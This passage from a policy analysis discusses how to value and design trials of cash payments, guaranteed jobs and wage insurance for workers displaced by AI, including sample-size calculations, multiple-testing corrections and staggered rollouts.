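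The German pilot can serve as an example. Recipients' general life satisfaction rose by about 0.35 SD. If one SD is 2 points:

gain = 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points

value per year = 0.7 × £13,000 = £9,100

The range is £7,000 to £11,200. With lost revenue included, the payment cost about €15,500 a year, or roughly £13,400 at 86 pence to the euro. The gain in life satisfaction was therefore worth about two thirds of the cost while the payments lasted, and the gains continued afterwards. If life satisfaction kept 91% of its improvement for the next 18 months, as the combined wellbeing index did, the total value would be about £39,700, against a cost of about £40,100. The result depends heavily on the assumed SD. If it were 1.5 points, the value would be a quarter lower.

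Discounting future wellbeing by 1.5% a year, as HM Treasury does, would make little difference over five years. *Social impact made simpler* gives the £13,000 in 2019 prices, and raising it in line with inflation would slightly favour the payment.

A ministry can compare schemes by wellbeing-years per pound of net public cost, as Frijters and Krekel (2022) recommend, instead of putting a money value on wellbeing. The German payment cost about £19,000 per wellbeing-year while it lasted, which a ministry could compare with the cost per wellbeing-year of a job guarantee or better mental health care. With either method, adding the result to the MVPF would double-count some benefits, because life satisfaction already reflects much of what the money bought.

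The two methods give very different results for the American (OpenResearch) and German trials. By MVPF they look nearly identical, at 0.96 and 0.93. By wellbeing-years, the American payments achieved almost nothing after the first year. The MVPF values the extra spending and free time that recipients chose at what they cost, while wellbeing-years count them only if recipients later say they are more satisfied. Neither method counts a stronger sense of purpose unless it also raises life satisfaction, and retirement studies suggest that people can be satisfied with their lives while losing some purpose.

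Wellbeing-years also depend on how people use the scale. HM Treasury's method assumes that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone. If people's standards change over time, their answers drift. Comparing recipients with a control group removes drift that affects both groups equally, such as a national change in mood, but not drift that the payment causes, for example if recipients begin to compare themselves with richer people.

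Even a question that sounds factual can have this problem. In the OpenResearch study, 28% of the control group said a health problem or disability limited the work they could do, and the payment raised that share by 4.2 percentage points. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more often and received more diagnoses, or that people who work less may become more likely to see themselves as disabled. Medical records could help separate these explanations. Wherever possible, a ministry should pair each self-report with something others can count.

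People compare themselves with others, which also makes it harder to apply a trial's result to a national scheme. HM Treasury notes that its money value ignores the satisfaction people lose when others consume more. Recipients in a small trial gain relative to their neighbours, so some of their extra satisfaction might disappear if everyone got the same payment.

### Limits fixed in advance

A third approach, the dashboard, keeps the outcomes separate and sets a limit for each before the trial starts. This is close to current British practice. The UK government tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold, and to list effects they can't express in money alongside those they can. The table applies four invented limits to the OpenResearch results.

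| Outcome | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | Falls by no more than 35 cents per dollar paid | 28 cents, with a range of roughly 15 to 41 | Unclear |
| Tax revenue | Falls by no more than 10 cents per dollar paid | About 4 cents | Probably met |
| Food hardship | Lower than in the control group in the final year | No clear difference by the end | Missed |
| Life satisfaction | Higher than in the control group in the final year | No gain | Missed |

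The household income result shows why the rules must account for uncertainty. The estimate is below the limit, but its uncertainty range includes values above it. A ministry could require the whole range to fall within the limit before expanding a scheme, and continue the trial if the range crosses the limit.

When an outcome misses its limit, that should trigger the decision it was measured to inform. If hardship returns because rents have risen, raising the payment with prices may be the remedy, whereas a lasting fall in life satisfaction would be a reason to reconsider the whole scheme. Politicians have to choose the limits, because trials can't determine how much lost output a reduction in hardship is worth.

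For effects without a price, officials can calculate the switching value, the amount the effect would have to be worth for the scheme to break even. In the German case, the gains that the MVPF leaves out, such as more purpose and more help for friends and relatives, would have to be worth at least €94 a month per recipient. Voters and ministers can debate that figure more easily than an unpriced benefit.

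The question about purpose asks people to judge their own lives by their own standards, and the British government already puts it to the public without acting on individual answers. Some critics would still leave it out, because they think a government has no business judging whether its citizens' lives are meaningful. They have a point that officials could misuse the results, for example by making recipients attend courses or do community work if their sense of purpose was weak. But leaving purpose out would favour cash over jobs by default, because it would omit one of the things a job might provide. A reasonable safeguard is to state in advance that results on purpose can lead to new voluntary offers but never affect anyone's eligibility.

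### Guarding against chance findings

Nine outcomes leave plenty of room for a lucky result. If the payment did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is:

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

The OpenResearch team dealt with this by ranking its tests. It built summary indices at two levels, combining survey questions into components and components into families. The job quality family, for instance, has six components. To build an index, the team put every answer on a common scale, reversed some so that a higher score always meant a better result, and averaged the estimates.

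It then calculated an adjusted p-value, or q-value, for each result. The simplest version of the method, which Benjamini and Hochberg devised in 1995, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With nine tests, the analyst compares the smallest with 0.56% (5% divided by nine), the next with twice that, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The result with the largest p-value below its own threshold counts as a finding, and so does every result with a smaller p-value. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.2%, 3% and 4%, and the rest are above 5%. All five are below the usual 5% cutoff, but only the first three still count as findings after the correction.

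The team corrected the main result for each family for multiple testing only alongside the main results for other families. It tested detailed questions more strictly, correcting them together with everything ranked above them in the same family. Researchers could therefore ask dozens of detailed questions without weakening the main tests.

An outcome's rank can determine whether a result remains significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The fall in recipients' employment did, with a p-value of about 1.6% and a q-value of 3.3%. The fall in the combined hours of participants and their partners had a much lower p-value, about 0.15%, but its q-value was 17.5% because the team hadn't planned the analysis and had to place it in the lowest rank. A ministry that cares about whole households should therefore put household earnings in the top rank from the start, perhaps with hardship and life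 satisfaction, and place the other six outcomes below them.

In an index, a gain on one question can cancel a loss on another. A ministry should therefore publish the result for every question as well as the averages, as Vivalt and colleagues did.

### How much weight to give hours worked

All three methods need a value for work that recipients give up, and that value depends on how much employers want their labour. When jobs are plentiful, an employer who loses a worker may struggle to replace them. The economy loses what that person would have produced, and the government loses the tax. When jobs are scarce, someone else may take over the hours:

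work lost = hours given up × (1 − share that others take over)

German recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. If previously unemployed people filled 80% of those hours at the same pay, the economy would lose about a quarter of an hour a week per recipient. Lost revenue would fall from €94 to about €19 a month, and the MVPF would rise from 0.93 to 0.98, even before counting savings on unemployment benefits. Payments could therefore spread scarce jobs among more people.

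Employers might also automate the job when a worker leaves. That would maintain output, but no unemployed person would get the job, and the government would still lose the tax on the wage, though it could tax the profits from the machine instead.

The aim of the policy also changes with the scale of job loss. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mainly temporary support for workers in one of its milder scenarios, but lasting income replacement for a large share of the workforce if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. It makes sense to count every lost hour of work against temporary support, because that support is partly meant to get people back to work. Lasting support assumes that many people won't find jobs, so a fall in hours is a poor measure of failure.

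A ministry could tie the weight on hours worked to the number of vacancies per unemployed person in the region. Hours would count in full when there was at least one vacancy for each job seeker, and at a quarter of their value when there was one for every four. The rule is crude, but setting it in advance would stop anyone from adjusting the weight to suit the result.

Critics can reply that when people stop working, the harm goes beyond lost output. Their skills become outdated, their status may suffer, and some never fully recover from a long spell without a job. They can also lose bargaining power. Chan and colleagues liken people who depend on a state income to spouses who depend on a partner's income, who are less able to leave an unhappy relationship and are vulnerable if the support ends.

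Kasy and Lehner make the opposite case about bargaining. A guaranteed payment gives workers something to fall back on, so they can refuse bad conditions or leave an abusive boss. Being able to leave strengthens their position even if they never quit. This is convincing when the employer needs the worker, but much less so when a machine could do the job, because the employer then loses little if the worker leaves. Workers may therefore lose the most bargaining power in the same conditions that make lost hours of work seem to matter little.

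Total hours don't show this risk. Ten people who each work four fewer hours a week reduce total hours as much as one person who leaves a 40-hour job, but only the person who leaves is likely to lose skills or contacts. A ministry could give hours less weight when jobs are scarce and still set a separate limit on long absences, for example by capping the share of recipients who want a job but have been out of work for more than two years. It could also track what people earn when they return, to see whether time away lowered their pay.

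## Trials to run before scaling up

A ministry that has chosen its outcomes and limits still needs a trial that can measure them for the right people over the right period. A repeat of the OpenResearch study would again include few displaced workers, have a known end date, and leave neighbours' incomes unchanged. Widerquist (2024), in *Problems With Pilot Projects*, calls the gap between what an experiment can show and what policymakers want to know "enormous", and doubts that clearer caveats will close it. Better trial designs can close parts of the gap, but their costs vary widely.

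### Enrolling workers before a layoff

Researchers could recruit people who still have jobs in occupations exposed to AI, survey their mood, savings and sense of purpose, and get permission to use their payroll records. When participants lose their jobs, a computer would randomly assign them to receive payments or join a control group. The team could measure how far these measures fall after a layoff and how much of that loss the payments reverse, which no trial has yet shown.

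The number of people a trial must recruit depends on how often workers lose their jobs. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that 21 million American workers are laid off or fired each year, about 13% of the roughly 160 million people in work. Detecting a 4-percentage-point difference in employment takes about 2,400 displaced people in each of two groups, so at a 13% rate of job loss, a trial would have to follow about 37,000 workers for a year. Office workers probably lose their jobs less often. At 5% a year, the trial would need 96,000 workers for one year or about 34,000 for three.

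Waiting would cost much less than the payments. The German pilot paid its control group €10 per survey. At that rate, surveying 37,000 workers twice would cost €740,000, plus staff. Paying 2,400 people $12,000 each would cost about $29 million a year.

The team could also hold the draw at enrolment and tell workers the result, so that some know they will receive payments if they lose their job. Comparing the two groups would show whether knowing this changes what people do while still employed, such as whether they retrain. Surveys would cost more, because most people in both groups would never be laid off. A trial should also enrol final-year students, since AI's clearest effect so far is that firms hire fewer young people. Their payments could start if they had no job six months after graduating.

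### Cash, a job or wage insurance

The same trial could divide displaced workers into four groups, which would get cash, the offer of a job or a paid community role, wage insurance, or only the usual benefits. As in the Bangladeshi camps, the cash should equal what the job pays after tax, so that any difference in wellbeing between those two groups comes from the work.

Wage insurance pays only people who take a worse-paid job, so the ministry can't match it in this way, but it could match the budget instead. Someone whose pay fell from $80,000 to $45,000 would receive half the loss, or $17,500 a year. If 60% of the group took jobs that entitled them to that amount, the cost would average $10,500 per person assigned, slightly less than $12,000 in cash.

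Displaced office workers might turn down gardening or carpentry, so the range of jobs matters. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites pilots that pay for jobs in teaching, libraries, community health, parks and the arts. It also invites guaranteed-job pilots modelled loosely on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young Americans on conservation projects in the 1930s.

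The number of people needed to detect a difference in wellbeing between two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / difference in SD)²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups requires 1,568 people per group. A trial with four groups has six pairs of groups to compare, and a strict correction for six tests raises the requirement to about 2,400 people per group, or about 9,700 in all.

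Refusals would raise the required sample size much further. The analyst has to compare everyone offered a job with everyone not offered one, because the people who accept are probably keener to work. If 40% accept and the job improves their wellbeing by 0.25 SD, the average gain among everyone offered one is only 0.1 SD. Detecting that gain takes about six times as many people as it would if everyone accepted, which is what happened in Marienthal.

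Jobs also cost more to provide than cash. The Marienthal scheme's €7.4 million budget works out at about €66,000 per eligible person over three and a half years, compared with €43,200 per recipient in the German pilot. At those rates, covering 2,400 people would cost €159 million with jobs and €104 million with cash. The net cost of the jobs is much lower for people who would otherwise claim benefits.

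A fifth group could choose between the cash and the job. The ministry could use the share who chose the job to decide how large a job scheme to build, and compare the group's wellbeing with that of the other groups to estimate how much having a choice affects it.

A ministry would need to offer guaranteed jobs in several towns to find out whether they replace ordinary jobs, or whether people stop looking for work while they wait to qualify. A trial that assigns individuals can't show either effect. Kasy (2025), in *Basic Income and Job Guarantee*, notes that a standard job-search model predicts such waiting if people prefer the guaranteed job. In Marienthal, however, people left short-term unemployment faster than in comparable towns, according to the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief, perhaps because the promise of a job kept them from becoming discouraged. Total employment rose by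 about 555 days per eligible worker, partly through ordinary jobs and self-employment. The evidence on displacement is less settled, because Kasy's slides mention a small rise in short-term unemployment that the brief did not find.

### A long guarantee beside a short one

A ministry could adapt GiveDirectly's Kenyan design to test the effects of a lasting payment, promising one group $1,000 a month for twelve years and another the same amount for three. Any difference in work, saving or training during the first three years would come from what the two groups expect to receive later. In the last months of the third year, the comparison would also show how much of the return to work in the OpenResearch study was due to the approaching end date. The ministry would have these results in about three years but would have to keep paying the first group for another nine.

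That commitment makes the trial expensive. At 3% interest, twelve years of payments are worth about $121,000 per person today, and three years about $34,000. With 2,400 people in each group, the twelve-year group would cost $290 million and the three-year group $83 million. Anthropic asks for longer pilots "at livable levels". Paying $2,700 a month, which replaces 40% of an $80,000 salary, would raise the cost of the twelve-year group to about $780 million.

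Recipients also have to believe the promise. If they suspect that the next government will cancel the payments, they will behave much like the three-year group, and the trial will understate the effect of a lasting scheme. It would help to put the whole sum into a trust at the start and to ask recipients in each survey how long they expect the payments to last.

### Paying whole towns

A saturation trial pays most or all residents of randomly chosen places, so it can detect changes in wages, rents and neighbours' incomes. A ministry would need many towns, because with only one paid town and one control town, a factory closure in either could hide the effect of the payments.

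Suppose the ministry wants to detect a 2-point change in employment from a base of 58%. If it assigned individuals, the usual formula would give:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / 0.02)² × 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 9,550

People in one town share employers and a housing market, so their outcomes resemble each other and each extra interview adds less information. The within-town correlation measures this resemblance. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

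design effect = 1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × within-town correlation

With 500 people surveyed per town and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6. Each group then needs about 57,000 people, which means 115 paid towns and as many control towns. If each paid town has 10,000 adults and every one of them gets $12,000 a year:

115 × 10,000 × $12,000 = $13.8 billion a year

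The number of paid towns needed depends heavily on the assumed correlation. The trial would need 67 at a correlation of 0.005 and 210 at 0.02. Interviewing more people in each town would reduce the number only slightly. Even if the ministry had employment records for all 10,000 adults in each town, the trial would still need 97 paid towns, because the differences between towns would remain.

Corinth and Mayhew calculate that all 122 US pilots from 2017 to 2025 paid out $481 million, about 3.4% of one year's cost. The $200 million that Anthropic has committed to research trials and programme evaluations would cover about five days.

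Cheaper designs give up precision, or the ability to see effects on a whole town. The table counts only payments to recipients.

| Design | People paid | Payments a year | Smallest employment effect it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 towns of 10,000 adults | 1,150,000 | $13.8 billion | 2 points |
| 43 such towns, adjusted for past employment | 430,000 | $5.2 billion | 2 points |
| 29 such towns | 290,000 | $3.5 billion | 4 points |
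| 115 places of 1,000 adults | 115,000 | $1.4 billion | 2 points |
| Scattered individuals, equal groups | 9,550 | $115 million | 2 points |
| Scattered individuals, four controls for each recipient | 5,970 | $72 million | 2 points |
| Scattered individuals, four controls for each recipient | 1,490 | $18 million | 4 points |

The second row assumes that each town's past employment rate explains three quarters of the differences between towns, which may be optimistic if AI affects towns unevenly. Using very small places would save a lot of money, but their residents often work and shop elsewhere, so wages and rents there would barely change. Measuring those changes is the main reason to pay everyone in a place.

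Assigning individuals rather than whole towns measures the effect on employment for less than a hundredth of the cost. A ministry could therefore run one trial that assigns individuals, to measure work and wellbeing, and a separate trial in a few dozen towns to measure rents and wages. Paying different shares of adults in different towns, as Egger and colleagues did with poor households in Kenya, would reduce the cost further and show how the effects grow as more people are paid, but it would give a less precise estimate of the effects of paying every adult in a town.

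Neither kind of trial would test the effects of the taxes needed for a national scheme. The ministry could test some of those effects by reducing the payment as recipients earn more, as in a negative income tax, which would also lower the cost.

### What the available money could buy

The $481 million spent on American pilots produced less evidence than it could have. According to Corinth and Mayhew, 52 of the 122 pilots have published results on individuals, and 30 pilots had fewer than 100 recipients. The same money would have covered payments for a single three-year trial with about 11,100 recipients and four controls for each, with each control getting $50 a month. Surveys and staff would have cost extra, but that trial could have detected an employment effect as small as 1.5 percentage points. Many cities ran pilots mainly to help residents, so it would be unfair to judge all of the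 $481 million as research spending.

On the same basis, Anthropic's $200 million could fund a trial that pays 4,630 recipients for three years and can detect an effect of about 2.3 points. But Anthropic mainly plans to fund projects of $5 million to $30 million, though it says it can go higher for projects with unusual potential. The OpenResearch payments alone cost $36 million. A $30 million trial could pay about 690 people and detect an employment effect of about 6 points, which is larger than any of the four big American trials found. It could also detect a wellbeing gain of 0.12 SD, well below the gain in the German pilot. Grants of this size are therefore better suited to comparing the effects of cash and jobs on mental health and purpose than to settling the dispute about work.

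Anthropic also has a stake in the results, since evidence that payments make up for lost jobs would make its products easier to defend. Publicly registering the plan in advance and giving the researchers an unconditional right to publish would reduce that concern.

A government could pay for a larger trial itself. In 2025, US representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced a bill proposing a three-year federal pilot with 20,000 participants (Kanapi, 2025, *Three-Year Guaranteed Income Pilot Program for 20,000 Americans Could Combat Jobs Losses*). If half of them were controls, the pilot could detect an effect of about 2 points. The payment would equal the local rent for a two-bedroom home or a sum set by the health secretary. Linking it to rent would protect recipients in expensive cities but make it hard to separate the effect of a larger payment from that of living in an expensive place.

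### Drawing lots in a real rollout

A government that has already decided to introduce a scheme can rarely enrol everyone on the same day. If it draws lots to decide which districts start first, the later districts form a control group, and the payments cost no more than they would have without the trial. Suppose 400 districts join a national scheme and 200 of them start a year early. With 500 people surveyed in each district, the comparison could detect a change in employment of about 1.5 percentage points, which is smaller than the $13.8 billion trial could detect.

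The comparison between early and later districts lasts only until the later ones join, so it can't measure slow effects unless the government holds a few districts back for longer. People in the later districts also know they will get the money, which may change their behaviour before it arrives. The Marienthal scheme had two random start dates and dealt with this problem by adding comparison towns. Kasy sets out which comparison measures which effect.

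| Comparison | Effect it measures |
|---|---|
| Early group and late group, while the late group waits | Having the job |
| Late group and unemployed people in other towns, over the same months | Expecting the job |
| Both groups and unemployed people in other towns, once everyone has started | Total effect on participants |
| Short-term unemployed people in the town and in a weighted mix of similar towns | Effect on people who don't yet qualify |

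A national scheme could copy this structure if some districts stayed outside it for the first year or two.

Lotteries also suit schemes that can't fund everyone who qualifies. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would help workers displaced by AI and could start at about $700 million a year. At $12,000 a person, that would support about 58,000 people. If more applied, drawing lots would arguably be fairer than serving whoever applied first, and the applicants not drawn would form a control group of several thousand people.

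### A trial that waits for unemployment to rise

Most of the American pilots ran while jobs were easy to find. To learn how payments work when jobs are scarce, a ministry could prepare a trial in advance and start it when unemployment passes a set level. It would first need the legal authority, a payment system, a baseline survey and a list of willing participants, which could be the workers recruited from exposed occupations. To detect a 4-point effect, the ministry would have to set aside about $54 million to pay 1,490 people for three years.

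Anthropic ties its policy recommendations to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. A ministry could set a trigger between the first two, such as a three-month average of 7% in a region. Unemployment alone might miss AI's early effects, because young people shut out of office jobs often find other work. A second trigger could be a sharp fall in hiring in one occupation. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and the share of adults in the labour force.

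Regions that have just passed a threshold often improve without help, because some were having an unusually bad few months. The ministry should therefore choose recipients by lottery within these regions, instead of comparing the regions with the rest. An ordinary recession could also start the trial. Researchers would then learn little about AI itself, but they would still learn how recipients behave when there are few vacancies.

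The ministry could also rehearse a rapid expansion of payments, which would show how many people an agency can reach in a month and how many eligible people it misses. Anthropic suggests a similar "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands selected training and job-placement programmes to see how well they work at a larger scale.

### Keeping participants and records

The Los Angeles trial paid recipients $38.4 million, slightly more than the OpenResearch study did, but it lost 55% of its participants and had no official records to make up for the missing data. The OpenResearch study paid its 2,000 controls $50 a month, which probably helped it keep nearly all of them. Those payments cost $3.6 million over three years, a tenth of what the study paid recipients. Paying the 4,992 controls in Los Angeles the same monthly amount for the trial's single year would have cost about $3 million,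 less than a tenth of what that trial paid recipients.

Researchers can check payroll records and time diaries against each other, but they need participants' permission for both and should ask for it before the draw. In the German pilot, Bernhard and colleagues had social security records for 93% of recipients but only 81% of controls. If people in the control group who were doing badly were less willing to share their records, the comparison would be biased. A ministry could make permission to link records a condition of entry, so that anyone who refuses does so before the groups are assigned. The permission should last for decades, as in the OpenResearch study, because effects on children and pensions take that long to appear.

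Researchers should also collect forecasts before the first payment and publish them with the results. *Basic Income* (2026), a summary by WU Vienna, where one of the German pilot's leaders works, says that both the public and academic experts substantially overestimated the pilot's effect on work, but doesn't say by how much. Publishing forecasts makes it harder to claim afterwards that everyone knew the answer. Forecasts also help a ministry decide which trials to fund, because a trial may be less necessary when all the forecasters agree.

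Small pilots can follow the same discipline. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, published an evaluation plan for the city's pilot that covers attrition checks and sample size calculations. The plan applies a strict correction for multiple tests to the main outcomes and a looser one to exploratory questions.

### When three years is too long

The OpenResearch payments began in November 2020, and the team published its employment results in July 2024. ChatGPT came out in between. A trial that started in 2027 on the same schedule would produce results around the end of 2030, by which time AI might have changed the jobs its participants were looking for. Anthropic raises this objection in its research agenda, argues that an early signal can be more useful than a late answer, and asks researchers to publish at milestones.

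The objection is stronger for some questions than others. How people divide extra money between spending, saving and time off probably changes slowly, so a study from the early 2020s can still inform a budget in the 2030s, but the time a displaced analyst takes to find another job could change within a year.

Publishing results early means testing the main outcome more than once, which raises the chance of a false finding. If a payment does nothing and the team tests the outcome five times as the data accumulate, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%. The registered plan should therefore set a stricter threshold for each early test.

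Early results also have to predict later ones. Researchers can estimate from older data how an early outcome relates to a later one and use that to project a trial's later effect. Suppose that, in past records, people earned $900 less in the fifth year for each extra month they were out of work in the first. If a payment adds half a month out of work in the first year, the projected loss is $450 in the fifth. The projection is right only if the payment affects later earnings solely through time out of work. If recipients used those weeks to train, the projected loss would be too large.

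Early results from a cash-transfer trial may not predict later ones. A ministry that extrapolated from the first year of the OpenResearch study would have overestimated the later gains in happiness and underestimated the later loss of work. In the German pilot, however, the wellbeing gains hardly changed. Before relying on early indicators, researchers could use each trial's first-year results to predict its third-year results and measure the error.

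### Shifting participants towards what works

Researchers can also save time by changing how they assign participants during a trial. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) explains the case for this approach, called adaptive assignment. Governments often care more about which of several programmes works best than about whether any one of them has a significant effect. In an adaptive trial, participants join in waves, and the team uses results from earlier waves to decide how many people in the next wave to put in each programme. The oldest method, Thompson sampling, sets each programme's share equal to the probability that it is the best.

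This quickly starves the other programmes of participants, which makes it hard to learn whether the leader really is better. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann therefore proposed exploration sampling, which assigns participants in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the programme is the best. Suppose that after the first wave the probabilities are 60% for a guaranteed job, 30% for cash and 10% for wage insurance:

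| Programme | Probability of being best | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed job | 60% | 60% | 44% |
| Cash | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| Wage insurance | 10% | 10% | 17% |

Exploration sampling never assigns more than half of a wave to the leading programme. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that one claim in the published theorem behind the method is false, that it reduces the expected loss from choosing the wrong policy at the best possible rate. The method still keeps enough people in the weaker programmes to compare them, but a ministry shouldn't treat it as proven optimal.

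Adaptive trials also complicate the final estimates. A programme that does badly in the first wave by chance gets too few participants later to average out the bad luck, so it looks worse than it is. Statisticians can correct for this if they know each participant's probability of entering each programme, so the ministry has to record those probabilities and can't leave assignment to an opaque algorithm. If vacancies fall between waves, a programme that got most of its participants in the later wave will also look worse than it is, unless the team compares people only within the same wave.

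Adaptive assignment suits short programmes, such as help with job search or different ways of advertising wage insurance, better than payments that last three years. With three-year payments, the next wave would have to start before the main results of the last one were known, so the team would have to rely on the same early indicators that were misleading about wellbeing in the OpenResearch study.

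### Acting first and evaluating along the way

A faster alternative is to start the policy and learn from it, because trial results published in 2030 would come too late for people who lose their jobs in 2027. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace does not justify failing to help workers now.

A rough calculation can show how long a trial is worth waiting for. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two schemes, and the better one is worth €100 a month more to each displaced worker for ten years. If there is a 30% chance that a trial would change the ministry's choice, the trial is worth 0.3 × €100 × 120 months, or €3,600 per worker. Suppose also that having no scheme costs each worker €300 a month, after allowing for what the scheme would cost taxpayers. On these invented figures, the trial's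 value would offset a delay of twelve months, so a one-year trial would about break even and a three-year wait would do more harm than good.

The calculation leaves out the risk that a bad scheme will be hard to stop. Once millions of people rely on a payment, withdrawing it could hurt them badly and lose a government the next election, so a hurried first choice may last for decades. This is a reason to start with schemes that end automatically. According to WU Vienna, the German researchers are discussing basic income for limited phases of life, which people could use for training, caring for someone or getting through a crisis. A government could offer this temporary income to displaced workers, choosing them by lottery if there were more applicants than places. The law could set a date after which new applicants would not be paid unless parliament voted to continue the scheme.
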